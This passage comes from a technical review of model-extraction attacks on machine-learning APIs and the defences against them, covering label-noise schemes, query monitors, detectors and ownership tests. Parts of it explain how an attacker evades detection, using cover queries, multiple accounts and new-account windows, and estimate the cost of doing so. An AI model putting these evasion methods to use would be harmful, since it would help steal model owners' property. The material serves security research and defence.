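How much the cache helps depends on which inputs the API accepts. Every feature in the Mushrooms data is a category, such as cap colour, so a server that accepted only valid categories would leave an attacker with no near-duplicates. It would also rule out ordinary line search. A CIFAR-10 image, by contrast, has as many as 6,144 near-duplicates that differ from it by one step in a single colour value.

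### The query-flooding attack

*Mitigating Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack on Regression Models with High-Dimensional Gaussian Mechanism* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that uses averaging against models protected by differential privacy. For a linear or logistic regression with d features, the attacker prepares d + 1 linearly independent queries and sends each one r times. The attacker averages the r answers to each query to estimate the noise-free answer, then solves the resulting equations for the model's weights.

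Li and colleagues tested the attack on three logistic regressions protected by BDPL. The table gives the extraction rates.

| Total queries | Mushroom | Iris | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 61% | 62% | 67% |
| 5,000 | 75% | 81% | 85% |
| 10,000 | 81% | 88% | 88% |
| 15,000 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| 20,000 | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Yan and colleagues, who include several members of the earlier group, later made the attack set r automatically. The attack starts with two copies of each query and doubles the number until the 95% confidence interval around the average is narrow enough. Against BDPL at ε = 1.0 and Δ = 1/8, the extraction rate and the replicas' accuracy stayed above 80% on all four datasets, close to the results without a defence.

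These results may not hold against the published version of BDPL. The attack as described sends identical queries, and BDPL's cache answers them all with the same stored label. Neither paper mentions this cache. Li and colleagues dismiss blocking duplicates as impractical, but the cache defeats the attack without blocking them. An attacker would have to alter each copy slightly, which neither paper tests.

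Yan and colleagues also used a privacy budget of ε = 1.0, a hundred times larger than the 0.01 in most of Zheng and colleagues' experiments. At ε = 1.0 the flip probability is only 16%, and five answers are enough to recover a label. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how many queries the attack would need at ε = 0.01.

It is also unclear how the attack gets its equations. If the API returns only labels, coded as 0 and 1, the averages under BDPL at ε = 0.01 approach 0, 0.465, 0.535 or 1. From these an attacker can learn the true label and whether the query lies in the zone, but not the score that the linear equation needs. The published algorithms have no step for obtaining that score. The rule for choosing r has a similar problem, because it tests for Gaussian or Laplace noise and flipped labels are neither. For nonlinear neural networks, Yan and colleagues instead train a replica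 on the averaged answers, which does work with labels.

The shortage of equations may help explain the Iris results. That model has four features, so the basic attack needs only five different queries. Sending 20,000 queries would mean repeating each one 4,000 times. This could make the five labels practically certain, but the attacker would still have labels for only five different queries.

### Raising the noise as the model leaks

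Both groups blame the attack's success on a fixed privacy budget, which gives every answer noise from the same distribution. Yan and colleagues' monitoring-based mechanism, MDP, reduces the budget as a client learns more. It compares each query and its answer with the model's training data and scores how strongly they correlate, weighted by the information in the data. It then subtracts whatever the client had already learned from earlier queries. The running total is the leakage L. The owner sets a limit L_t and a total budget ε, and the next answer gets the budget

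εᵢ = √(p · (L_t − L)), where p = 9ε² / (4L_t³)

This value of p makes the area under the curve, from no leakage up to the limit, equal to ε. Yan and colleagues illustrate the curve with L_t = 10 and ε = 20/3, which gives p = 0.1. If BDPL added the noise, a query in the zone would get a wrong label 16% of the time with no leakage, 21% when leakage reached half the limit, 30% at nine-tenths and 50% at the limit.

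The full algorithm also deducts each εᵢ from the total and recalculates p from what remains, so noise rises with the number of answers even if leakage doesn't. The formula gives the first answer a budget of 1.5ε/L_t, so the starting noise depends on the units the owner uses to measure leakage.

Yan and colleagues compared their monitor with an earlier one called Warning, which tracks leakage by fitting decision trees to a client's queries. The target was a logistic regression for spam email with 46 features, and the owner wanted an alert at 60% extraction. The new monitor's estimate passed 60% after 17 copies of each query, or 799 queries, when the replica's real extraction rate was 69.9%. Warning's estimate passed 60% after 36 copies, or 1,692 queries, when the real rate was 89.9%.

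With noise added, MDP held the replicas' accuracy between 50% and 60%, little better than guessing between two classes. The protected model's accuracy varied from about 84% to 96%, depending on the budget and the leakage limit. Honest clients who send many ordinary queries could be among those who get less accurate answers, since queries that resemble the training data are scored as leaking more. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that MDP slows the attack without eliminating it and works less well on models with many features. They mostly leave the problem of colluding clients to the design of the service.

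Varying the noise does not by itself stop an attacker from averaging it out. The law of large numbers, which both papers use to explain the attack, doesn't require every answer to have the same noise distribution, and an attacker can give the less noisy answers more weight. MDP's strength comes from its shrinking total budget. A budget of 1, spread over any number of answers, is well below the roughly 5 needed to determine even one label with 95% confidence. This effectively limits the number of useful answers, and an honest client with many borderline cases reaches that limit too.

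Li and colleagues' countermeasure is for regression models that return scores. It sorts incoming queries into random groups of d + 1, calculates a new set of budgets for each group, and adds Gaussian noise to both the query and the answer. They argue that the attacker can't predict the noise because the budgets keep changing. But an attacker who averages enough answers can cancel the noise without predicting it.

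### Noise that depends on the input

Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude that flipping every label with the same probability can't work. If the probability is below one half, the attacker can average the noise away, and at one half the service is useless. They see more promise in noise that depends on the input, as in a 2014 defence by Alabdulmohsin and others. The owner learns a Gaussian distribution of accurate halfspaces, and the server draws a new one to answer each query. Nearly all of these models agree on inputs far from the boundary, but they split almost evenly on inputs close to it.

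Alabdulmohsin and others tested this on 15 datasets. The attacker's error was typically about ten times as large as when the server used one fixed model, whether or not it added independent noise. Ordinary predictions lost no notable accuracy.

Chandrasekaran and colleagues then tried their own attacks, but neither of their query-creating algorithms recovered the model. The noise-tolerant algorithm creates queries very close to the boundary, where the server's answers were wrong about half the time. For some inputs they were wrong slightly more than half the time, so a majority vote gives the wrong label, and the attacker can't tell which inputs these are.

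BDPL doesn't have this protection, because its flip probability stays below one half right up to the boundary. The zone-less variant comes closer to having it, since the number of answers needed to determine a label keeps rising as queries approach the boundary. At ε = 0.16 and Δ = 1/8, determining the label of a query 0.001 from the boundary takes about 4,200 independent answers, and that number doubles each time the distance halves.

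A much simpler attack still defeated the Gaussian defence. It sends inputs xᵢ drawn at random from a sphere around the origin, records each answer yᵢ as +1 or −1, and computes

v = Σ yᵢxᵢ

Inputs on both sides of the boundary move the sum towards the positive side, because those on the negative side have their sign reversed. The components in other directions tend to cancel, so v points along the halfspace's weight vector. The answers must be right more often than wrong across the inputs as a whole, but the attacker does not need to know the true label of any particular input.

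Reaching an error of 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, or $1. A replica with that error disagrees with the original on about 3% of randomly chosen directions. Reducing the error to 0.001 took about 10 million queries, or $1,000. These runs used far fewer queries than the constant in the proof requires, so the proof does not guarantee their results.

Even so, the defence makes a precise copy take considerably more queries. The number this attack needs grows with 1/error², whereas under input-independent noise it grows only with log(1/error). An attacker satisfied with 97% agreement still needs relatively few. BDPL should do no better against this attack when the boundary is flat and passes through the origin. Its noise is then the same on both sides, which shortens v without changing its direction, and random inputs avoid the cache.

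### Independent label noise and no defence

The *Model Privacy* framework of Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) includes a theorem about this kind of noise for a linear classifier that returns only labels and an attacker who sends n random queries from the same distribution as honest clients. With no defence, the best attacker's error on the hardest such classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The rate is the same if the server flips each label independently with any fixed probability below one half. Wang and colleagues therefore call independent noise "essentially equivalent to No Defense".

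The equivalence covers the rate at which the error falls, but not the constant factor. Doubling the number of queries halves the error with or without noise, but noise can make the starting error much larger. The halfspace bounds suggest a factor on the order of 1/(1 − 2ρ)², or about 200 at BDPL's main setting. This matters to a thief who pays per query, though it doesn't change what the thief can eventually learn.

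The theorem assumes equal noise everywhere, whereas BDPL adds noise only near the boundary. The claim that BDPL works for any number of queries still fails, because the modified perceptron's guarantee covers every flip probability up to ρ, including zero. Both results are limited to linear classifiers, however, and neither gives a figure for a deep network.

### Why the extraction rate levelled off

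The attacker in BDPL's own experiments took every label at face value. In a line search, one wrong answer sends the search into the half of the interval that doesn't contain the boundary, and all later queries stay in that half. If a search makes five queries inside the zone, the chance that all five answers are true is only about 4%. The attacker then trained the replica without correcting for noise. These choices could explain why the extraction rate levelled off below the rate without a defence, even if averaging can reveal the boundary.

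The experiments also used too few queries to test the claim. With a factor of 200, 20,000 answers from inside the zone carry roughly as much information as 100 clean ones, and the Mushrooms logistic regression has 113 weights and a constant to determine. The attacker would do somewhat better than this, because the first few queries of each search lie outside the zone and get true labels. Still, a plateau at this point is about what we would expect if each answer carried very little information, and it doesn't show that further queries would be useless.

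The formula for noiseless halfspace extraction, 2d · log₂(1/error), gives about 1,500 queries for 113 features and an error of 0.01. Multiplying by 200 gives a rough estimate of the queries the attacker would need: 300,000, which is fifteen times 20,000 and would cost $30 at the Amazon rate. None of these papers tests BDPL with its cache on against an attacker who corrects for noise, so the estimate rests on theory and on experiments with other defences.

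### Giving neighbouring inputs the same noise

Near-duplicates help an attacker because BDPL draws noise separately for each one. An owner could instead divide the input space into small cells and make one random draw per cell, so that 540 neighbouring queries would share one draw. The attacker would then need answers from many different cells. For a linear model, these cells should be easy to find, since the flat boundary passes through many of them and the attacker can combine the answers. The defence would also create a new problem for honest clients, because in nearly half of the cells inside the zone, everyone with a similar case would get the same wrong answer.

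Wang and colleagues analyse an extreme version of shared noise. Their Constant Noising defence adds one fixed number s to the score before choosing the label, which shifts the whole boundary. If a loan model should approve applicants when x₁ + x₂ is above zero, the server might approve them only when the sum is above 0.1. Repeating a query always returns the same answer, so averaging cannot remove the noise. However many queries an attacker sends, the replica learns the shifted boundary, and its error stays proportional to the share of altered answers.

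Honest clients receive the shifted model too. If 5% of them fall between the two boundaries, that 5% get wrong answers, and in this example they are all applicants who should have been approved. A thief who copies the served model exactly gets a replica as good as the service that customers pay for, and it agrees with the hidden original on the other 95%. A thief who already had some correctly labelled cases might also estimate the shift, since it is only one number.

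Wang and colleagues prove that when an attacker uses nearest neighbours to copy a model that returns numbers, no defence can make the attacker's error grow faster, in order of magnitude, than the error it introduces for honest clients.

Some defences avoid this limit by exploiting a particular method of attack. Order Disguise targets attackers who fit a polynomial and choose its degree automatically. It adds errors that follow a polynomial of higher degree, so the attacker picks too complicated a model. In a simulation with a quadratic model, it was the only defence tested that harmed the attacker more than honest clients. Order Disguise depends on the owner guessing the attacker's method correctly.

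Wang and colleagues also tested their Misleading Shift defence on a language model that detects hate speech, trained on about 160,000 comments. Without a defence, 1,000 queries were enough to train a replica with 85% accuracy. Randomly shuffling some of the returned probabilities, independently for each query, barely slowed the attack. Misleading Shift instead raised the score of whichever class was most common among the queries. The resulting replicas labelled almost every comment the same way, and their F1 score, which measures how well they found the rarer class, was close to zero. This model returned probabilities, so the result doesn't carry over directly to APIs that return only labels. Honest clients also get scores tilted towards the common class, so if most comments are normal, the service becomes more likely to miss borderline hate speech.

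The owner can add noise that is similar for similar inputs, a compromise between drawing noise separately for each query and shifting every answer by the same amount. Wang and colleagues note that an owner who receives a whole batch of queries at once can sort them by value and add correlated noise in that order, which slows the attacker's learning. They add that a live API, which has to answer each query as it arrives, can correlate the noise only in order of arrival, and that an attacker who chooses queries one at a time may then learn the model faster.

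## Counting near-boundary queries, and extraction that needs few of them

BDPL adds noise to its answer whenever it detects a query near the boundary, regardless of which client sent it. An owner could instead leave the answers unchanged and track how often each client's queries fall near the boundary. One such query is little evidence of extraction, but a line search produces many in a row.

### A counter from digital watermarking

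*Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) took the idea of counting near-boundary queries from digital watermarking, which hides a pattern in an image or recording so that its owner can later identify copies. A detector reports whether the pattern is present, so someone who wants to remove it can keep altering the image and querying the detector until the answer changes. They are using yes-or-no answers to search for a decision boundary, much as in a label-only extraction attack. Watermarking researchers responded by defining a narrow strip along the boundary, called the security margin, and counting the queries that fell inside it.

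Quiring and colleagues built a similar margin for decision trees. A tree divides the input space into boxes, one for each leaf. The owner estimates how the training records in each box are distributed along each feature. The margin covers the edge of the box where training records are rare, so it is thin where many records lie close to an edge. Checking a query takes a few comparisons and, unlike the corner test, no extra model calls.

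For each leaf l, the server records the number of queries that reach it, nₗ, and the number that fall inside its margin, mₗ. It then averages the ratio over all L leaves:

φ = (1/L) · Σ mₗ/nₗ

The alarm goes off when φ exceeds 0.3, a threshold that Quiring and colleagues chose by cross-validation.

Suppose an attacker runs a binary search over the whole range of one feature, and the margin extends 1/16 of that range on either side of the boundary. The first query is at most 1/2 of the range from the boundary, the second at most 1/4 and the third at most 1/8. The fourth and all later queries are inside the margin, so a search of ten queries has a ratio of at least 0.7.

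A plain count would eventually flag every busy client. If 5% of an honest client's queries fall inside the margin and the limit is 100, the alarm goes off after about 2,000 queries. A ratio avoids this problem. Quiring and colleagues describe one set of counts for the whole tree and don't explain how to separate clients, so an owner would have to add a way to do this.

### How well the counter worked

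The researchers tested the counter against the 2016 decision-tree attack of Tramèr and others, which runs a line search along every feature of every leaf. The attack tells the leaves apart by their confidence scores, so it needs more than hard labels. Without a defence, it extracted every leaf of all five trees. The table shows the results when the server blocked the attacker at the first alarm, and when the attacker tried to avoid the alarm by sending 40 random "cover" queries for every real one.

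| Dataset | Queries to extract the whole tree | Queries before blocking | Leaves extracted before blocking | Leaves extracted with random cover queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 108 | 38 | 9% | 100% |
| Carseats | 871 | 148 | 20% | 46% |
| College | 2,216 | 244 | 10% | 8% |
| Orange Juice | 4,804 | 846 | 20% | 48% |
| Wine Quality | 9,615 | 978 | 11% | 11% |

Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) point out in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* that detection alone can't protect a model, so the owner also has to choose a response. Quiring and colleagues tried both blocking and returning random labels after the alarm. With random labels, the line searches found more and more boundaries that didn't exist, and the researchers stopped the attack after a million queries. It had extracted no more leaves than under blocking. But an honest client flagged by mistake would also get random labels,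 possibly without noticing.

Random cover queries defeated the defence on Iris, a small dataset with four features, but did not help the attacker on College or Wine Quality. One likely reason is that the margins lie where training records are rare, and values drawn evenly from a feature's range often land there, which can raise the ratio instead of lowering it.

Cover queries work better when they are real records. When the attacker knew 10% of the training data and used it for the 40 cover queries, the attack extracted between 29% and 76% of the leaves. With half of the training data, it extracted all five trees completely. The largest of these attacks would need about 394,000 queries, which would cost $39 at Amazon's 2019 price. However, an attacker with that much real data might not need line searches.

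### False alarms

To simulate honest clients, Quiring and colleagues sent the tree the half of each dataset held out from training. The final ratio never exceeded 0.2, so there were no false alarms. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from five random splits of each of five small datasets. It also covers only the ratio at the end of each sequence, and a server that checks after every query could raise a false alarm early on, when one or two borderline queries make up much of the total.

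A simplified example shows how much the alarm depends on honest clients' queries. Suppose the server computes one overall ratio for each client and raises an alarm when that ratio exceeds 0.3. Each honest query independently has the same chance of falling near the boundary. The table gives the probability that the alarm is on after a given number of queries.

| Share of honest queries near the boundary | After 20 queries | After 100 queries | After 500 queries |
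|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.7% | 0.6% | under 0.001% |
| 35% | 58% | 83% | 99% |

Waiting for more queries solves the problem for the client with a 20% share, but makes a false alarm almost certain for the client with a 35% share. Shares this high are realistic. In the best image classifier that Ngnawé and colleagues tested, about a third of ordinary test images were correctly classified but close to the boundary. A bank that sends only its difficult loan applications to a model could have an even higher share.

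When few clients are thieves, even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged clients are honest. Suppose a service has 10,000 clients, ten of them thieves, and checks each client after 100 queries. At a false-alarm rate of 0.6%, it flags about 60 honest clients. If it also catches all ten thieves, six out of seven flagged clients are honest.

### Inputs with many features

A margin on every feature also becomes less useful as the number of features grows. Suppose 2% of honest queries fall inside the margin for any one feature, independently of the others. The share that falls inside at least one margin is

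1 − 0.98ᵈ

for d features. With four features this is about 8%, with 17 it is 29%, and with 100 it is 87%. With the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, practically every honest query is inside some margin. The owner could keep the total at 20% by making each margin much thinner, so that it caught only about 0.007% of honest queries, but a line search would then spend fewer of its queries inside it.

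Decision trees partly avoid this, because a leaf has edges only in the features that the tree tests on the way to it. The usual image classifiers have no such boxes, so their owners would have to count queries with one of the other distance measures. In an ordinary image classifier, the true distance to the boundary is tiny for nearly every photograph, and the corner test misses most of a Euclidean zone. The top-two margin is the most practical of the three measures, but it catches only attacks whose queries have nearly tied top scores.

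### Several accounts

An attacker with several accounts can divide the queries between them. In the decision-tree experiments, the server blocked the attacker after a tenth to a third of the queries needed to extract the whole tree. Quiring and colleagues didn't test multiple accounts, but if each new account started with a clean record and could continue from the results so far, three to ten accounts would be enough to finish.

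Keeping one record for all clients would remove the advantage of extra accounts, but honest traffic would then dilute the attack. If 20% of honest queries and 90% of attack queries fall inside the margin, the overall ratio passes 0.3 only when the attack makes up more than a seventh of all traffic. Honest queries would serve as cover, so the attacker wouldn't need to find suitable data and send cover queries itself. If the alarm did go off, the owner wouldn't know which accounts to block.

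An owner can try to link accounts through payment details or network addresses. That is ordinary fraud detection and doesn't depend on the decision boundary.

### Extraction with ordinary data

Attackers who train a replica on ordinary inputs don't need line searches. If their inputs resemble an honest client's, about the same share will fall near the boundary, so counting near-boundary queries won't reveal the attack. BDPL had the same problem with ActiveThief, lowering its extraction rate by at most four percentage points.

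Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, tested how much such data helps. They separated the attacker's data from the query policy, the rule for choosing what to send. Data from the same source as the model's training data is called in-distribution. Their simplest attacker had a random subset of the original training inputs, sent only those, and trained a replica on the model's answers.

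| Share of training inputs the attacker has | Replica's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Replica's accuracy, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| 50% | 92.1% | 81.9% |
| Original model | 95.5% | 83.6% |

MNLI is a language task in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Ten percent of CIFAR-10's training inputs is only 5,000 images. These figures are accuracies, not extraction rates.

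Adding images from other sources helped attackers who had little in-distribution data, but barely helped those who had more. The extra queries improved the replica by up to 50% when the attacker had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, but by at most 1.4% when the attacker had half of them. Shafran and colleagues conclude that access to in-distribution data matters more than the query policy.

They also compared three sources of labels: the API's full probabilities, its hard labels and the true answers from the dataset. The replicas performed almost equally well with all three and learned at about the same speed. Hiding the class scores therefore barely protects the owner against an attacker with suitable data. Probabilities gave some advantage to attackers who had little in-distribution data and used very different inputs for the rest.

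In another experiment, Shafran and colleagues had the server replace its answer with a made-up one whenever the model's highest probability fell below a threshold, using similar made-up answers for similar inputs. The accuracy of attackers who relied on unfamiliar images fell to about that of attackers who sent only in-distribution images, or below it. The effect was weaker on MNLI for queries made from real words or sentences, which are closer to the task's own data. Some boundary defences also use a low highest probability as a signal. In this experiment, the signal worked by picking out unfamiliar inputs, and it gave little protection against an attacker with familiar ones.

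### Is it still theft worth worrying about?

Shafran and colleagues argue that researchers often exaggerate the threat of model extraction, because an attacker with enough data has already paid much of the cost of building a model. They estimate that labelling the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images through an Amazon service would cost $2,400. An attack that generates its own images and sends 20 million queries saves money only if each query costs less than $0.00012. At the 2019 price of $0.0001, the attack would cost $2,000, a saving of only $400. An attacker with 3,000 suitable images could pay up to $0.80 per label and still break even.

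This argument is strongest for pictures of cats and lorries, which anyone can label. Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data is different. A hospital might have plenty of unlabelled scans but need expensive specialists to label them. A cheap API that labels scans would be worth copying, and the hospital's queries would look like those of any other hospital.

The attacker's data doesn't have to come from the original source either. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (*Attackers Can Do Better*, 2025) trained 180 replicas of each of three CIFAR-10 models, using only hard labels and between 1,000 and 45,000 queries. They used the original training images, images of the same classes from the larger CINIC-10 collection, and images from an image generator. Images of the same classes worked very well even when they were noticeably more varied than the originals. The attack with generated images matched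 earlier attacks that used no real data, using about a hundredth as many queries. An attacker who knows which classes a model recognises can therefore get useful inputs without searching for the boundary.

The replicas copied the original's correct answers much better than its mistakes. This is little reassurance to an owner who mainly wants to stop a competitor from selling a working copy, but it suggests that attackers who need the exact boundary still have a reason to query near it.

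### What searching near the boundary adds

The strongest argument for boundary queries comes from attacks made without suitable data. *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling* (Biton Dor and Mirsky, 2024) describes an attack called BAM that starts with random noise and uses no knowledge of the model's subject. It sends a batch of inputs, keeps those with the lowest top probability, adds noise to them to make the next batch, and repeats. After a few dozen rounds, or 140 for the largest images, the attacker trains a replica on all the answers.

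The table compares BAM with Black-Box Ripper, the most accurate of the earlier attacks in the test. The last column shows a version of BAM that kept the inputs with the highest top probability instead, using the same number of queries.

| Task | Original's accuracy | BAM | Black-Box Ripper | BAM with high-confidence inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 93% | 86%, 0.62 million queries | 83%, 410 million | 74% |
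| CIFAR-10 | 83% | 75%, 0.82 million | 71%, 604 million | 74% |
| Ten monkey species | 90% | 74%, 1.41 million | 63%, 86 million | 68% |

The high-confidence version used just as few queries, so the reduction in queries comes from the evolutionary search. Biton Dor and Mirsky draw the same conclusion and attribute the higher accuracy to boundary sampling. The gain was 12 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 5 on the monkey dataset, but only 1 on CIFAR-10.

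They also report that BAM needed as few as 4.3 queries per original training image. That ratio is for the monkey model and implies a training set of about 330,000 photographs, which looks doubtful for a collection of ten species. The ratios for the other two models were 12 and 16.

BAM is efficient compared with other attacks that start without any data, which is consistent with the finding that data matters more than query policy. Shafran and colleagues' attacker, which had 5,000 real CIFAR-10 images, used less than 1% as many queries as BAM, and its replica reached 79% accuracy. The two attacks' accuracies aren't directly comparable because the original models differed.

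BAM is also the kind of attack that a near-boundary counter should catch, because it keeps lowering the highest score, which drives its queries towards points where several classes tie. Even a rule based on the top score alone would detect these queries. Biton Dor and Mirsky acknowledge that such queries are rare in normal use and that an owner might detect them. They suggest spreading the queries over several users or devices, but didn't try it. An API that returns only labels stops the published version, because the attack needs probabilities to choose which inputs to keep.

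### Comparing an account's queries with the training data

Attacks that use ordinary images may never search for the boundary, so some newer defences measure how unusual a client's inputs are. *D-ADD* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares an account's recent queries with the model's training data. It assumes that honest queries, as a group, resemble the training data more closely than attack queries do, so a single honest query can look odd without causing an alarm.

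The defence uses the list of features that the network computes just before its final layer. In advance, the owner calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of these features for every class in the training data. The covariance matrix records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The server keeps the features of each account's latest N queries and calculates the same statistics. For each class c, it measures the gap between the training data (r) and the account (a) with the squared Fréchet distance:

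d_c = ‖μᵣ − μₐ‖² + tr[Σᵣ + Σₐ − 2(ΣᵣΣₐ)^(1/2)]

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The account's score is the average of these distances, weighted by the number of queries in each class.

With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1 across the training images of cats. An honest client whose cat images have a mean of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 1.1 scores 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. An attacker whose images have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 4 + 1 = 5. If the score exceeds a threshold, the server returns a random label.

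Most of the tests used N = 16. With ten classes, that often leaves only one or two queries per class, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix. For a single query, Σₐ is zero and the formula becomes the squared distance from the class mean plus a constant. D-ADD may therefore measure the average distance to the class means more than the shape of the distribution.

Photographs from honest users can differ from the training data in lighting, background or resolution. To allow for this, the detector first moves each query's features towards the class means, by an amount that depends on the predicted probabilities. A query with a confident prediction moves far towards one class mean, while an unfamiliar image with spread-out probabilities should hardly move. The paper gives two formulas for this step, which give different results for uncertain queries. Only the one with squared probabilities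 matches the description.

Mei and colleagues compared their detector with three others. One flags queries with a low top probability, which is also a crude check for closeness to the boundary. Another flags queries with high energy, a score computed from all the logits that is high when no logit is large. The third, PRADA, tests whether the distances between one account's queries follow a normal distribution. The table gives the share of attack queries that each detector missed when set to let 95% of honest queries through.

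| Model | Honest queries | Attack queries | Top probability | Energy | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34% | 35% | 96% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60% | 65% | 70% | 4.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 91% | 92% | 95% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 58% | 58% | 49% | 5.7% |

STL-10 is a separate collection of photographs that shares nine classes with CIFAR-10, so the last row tests honest clients whose pictures differ somewhat from the training data. Checking for a low top probability can work poorly against attackers who send ordinary images. In the Fashion-MNIST test, this check missed nine out of ten handwritten digits because the model confidently classified them as clothing.

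D-ADD's detector did far better, but these attackers sent only pictures from the wrong dataset. An attacker can mix in pictures like those an honest user would send. Suppose an account escapes detection whenever such pictures make up at least 10% of its window. By Mei and colleagues' formula, an attacker with H of these pictures can then send up to 10H queries undetected, or 10,000 queries with 1,000 pictures. A window of five would halve the number of queries but give less reliable statistics.

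An attacker could also exploit new accounts. D-ADD fills each new account's window with training images to avoid false alarms at the start. With a window of 16 and the same 10% assumption, the first 14 queries from any new account would pass, so sending 50,000 queries would take about 3,600 accounts. That is far more than the three to ten needed against the decision-tree counter, though a determined attacker might manage it where accounts are free.

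### What a query monitor cannot detect

D-ADD and the near-boundary counter share a limit with every defence that only observes queries. Let P be the distribution of an honest client's whole sequence of queries, and Q the distribution of a thief's. For any alarm based on these sequences,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. A thief who sends the same kind of data as honest clients has a TV of 0, so no alarm can catch thieves more often than it flags honest clients, however much computing power the owner uses.

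A thief who needs some unusual queries can hide them among ordinary ones. If each query independently has a probability η of being unusual and otherwise comes from the honest distribution, then after n queries

TV(P, Q) ≤ 1 − (1 − η)ⁿ

If 1% of an account's queries are unusual (η = 1%), the detection rate after 20 queries can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most 18 percentage points. After 500 queries the bound is above 99 points, so it no longer rules out reliable detection. Hiding queries this way takes 99 ordinary queries for each unusual one, but the attacker can also train on the answers to the ordinary queries.

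Monitoring can still be worthwhile against attackers who have no realistic data, and Mei and colleagues limit their claims to such attackers. They say extraction is unnecessary for anyone with enough in-distribution data. The hospital is an exception because its scans are unlabelled. Shafran and colleagues conclude that no defence can stop an attacker who can sample from the right distribution, unless the owner makes the model worse on that distribution.

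### Altering the model for everyone

In *MISLEADER*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) accept that attack queries may look like anyone else's, because large models now learn from broad public data and attackers can collect similar data. In their defence, also called MISLEADER, the owner serves every client from a replacement model trained to give answers that are accurate but hard to learn from, and does not try to pick out suspicious queries.

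Write f for the original, d for the replacement and f′ for a simulated thief's replica. The owner solves

min over d, max over f′ of E_P[ℓ(f(x), d(x))] − λ · E_P̃[ℓ(f′(x), d(x))]

Here ℓ measures how much two models' answers differ, P is the training data, and P̃ is the same data after random cropping, flipping, distortion and colour changes. The first term keeps the replacement close to the original. The second term favours a replacement that the thief's replica fails to match, and λ sets the weight of this second term.

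Training alternates between the simulated thief, which takes several steps towards copying the replacement's answers on the altered images, and the owner, who then adjusts the replacement to stay accurate while increasing the thief's error. Cheng and colleagues train several replacements with different architectures this way and average their probabilities, because earlier work found that attackers have more trouble copying a model whose architecture differs from their own model's.

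The two goals conflict because the replacement's answers must be good enough for customers and bad enough for thieves, even though the thief's images are only altered versions of the honest ones. An API that returns probabilities leaves some room for this, because the owner can change them without changing the predicted class. An API that returns only labels leaves less. The second term compares full probability distributions, so part of what the replacement gains in training may disappear when the server returns only the top class.

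## Testing a suspected copy by its distance to the boundary

A thief who sends ordinary data can get past a query monitor, but the owner can still query a rival's model after the theft to test whether it is a copy. The answers to these queries come from the suspected thief's server.

*Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposed an ownership test that looks for traces of the owner's private training data in a suspected copy. Training tends to move the decision boundary away from the training points, so they end up farther from it than other inputs. A copy trained on the original's answers should show some of the same pattern. The owner can check for it because they know which points the original was trained on.

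### Why training points lie farther away

Maini and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear two-class model. Each input has some informative features, which determine its label y (+1 or −1), and D features of pure noise with variance σ². Training goes through the m examples once, adding y times each input to the weights. The noise features therefore get the weights

w = Σ yᵢnᵢ

where nᵢ is the noise in example i. An input's margin is y·f(x), which is proportional to its distance from the boundary. For an unseen input with noise n, the noise contributes y⟨w, n⟩ to the margin, which averages zero. For a training example, w already contains the example's own noise, so the product includes ‖nᵢ‖², which averages Dσ². Hence

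average training margin − average unseen margin = Dσ²

This gap is hard to detect from a single input. In an example with 50,000 training inputs and 900 noise features, it is 900σ², but the standard deviation of one margin is about 6,700σ². A guess from one margin about whether the model trained on that input is right only about 53% of the time. Averaging the margins over all 50,000 training inputs and as many unseen ones reduces the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages to about 42σ², which makes a wrong verdict practically impossible.

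No owner would want to send 50,000 private inputs to a suspected thief, however. With ten of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference is 3,000σ², more than three times the gap. Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, work out what follows. If the owner makes an accusation whenever the difference exceeds half the expected gap, the probability of falsely accusing the maker of an independent model is

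1 − Φ(√(kD / 8m))

where k is the number of private inputs revealed and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For ten inputs in this example, the probability is 44%.

The practical version of the test requires statistical significance, so in this linear example, testing too few inputs would usually give an inconclusive result rather than a false accusation. But the proof gives no reason to expect ten inputs to be enough. The claim that ten are enough for deep networks, which can fit their training data much more closely, is based on experiments.

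### Gradient search and Blind Walk

If a court gives the owner full access to the suspected copy, the owner can use gradients to measure each image's distance to the decision boundary. For each image and each class, a method called MinGD searches for the smallest change that makes the model predict that class. It repeats the search with size measured by L1 distance, Euclidean distance and the largest change to any one feature. With ten classes, this gives 30 numbers per image. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, Maini and colleagues used only the ten most likely classes.

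Blind Walk needs only labels. The owner picks a random direction, moves the image in that direction one step at a time, and queries the suspected copy after each step until the label changes, then records the distance covered. If each step has a length of 0.5 and the label changes from "cat" to "dog" on the twelfth step, the recorded distance is 6. Maini and colleagues repeated this 30 times per image, drawing ten directions from each of three kinds of random noise, and stopped any walk that reached 50 steps.

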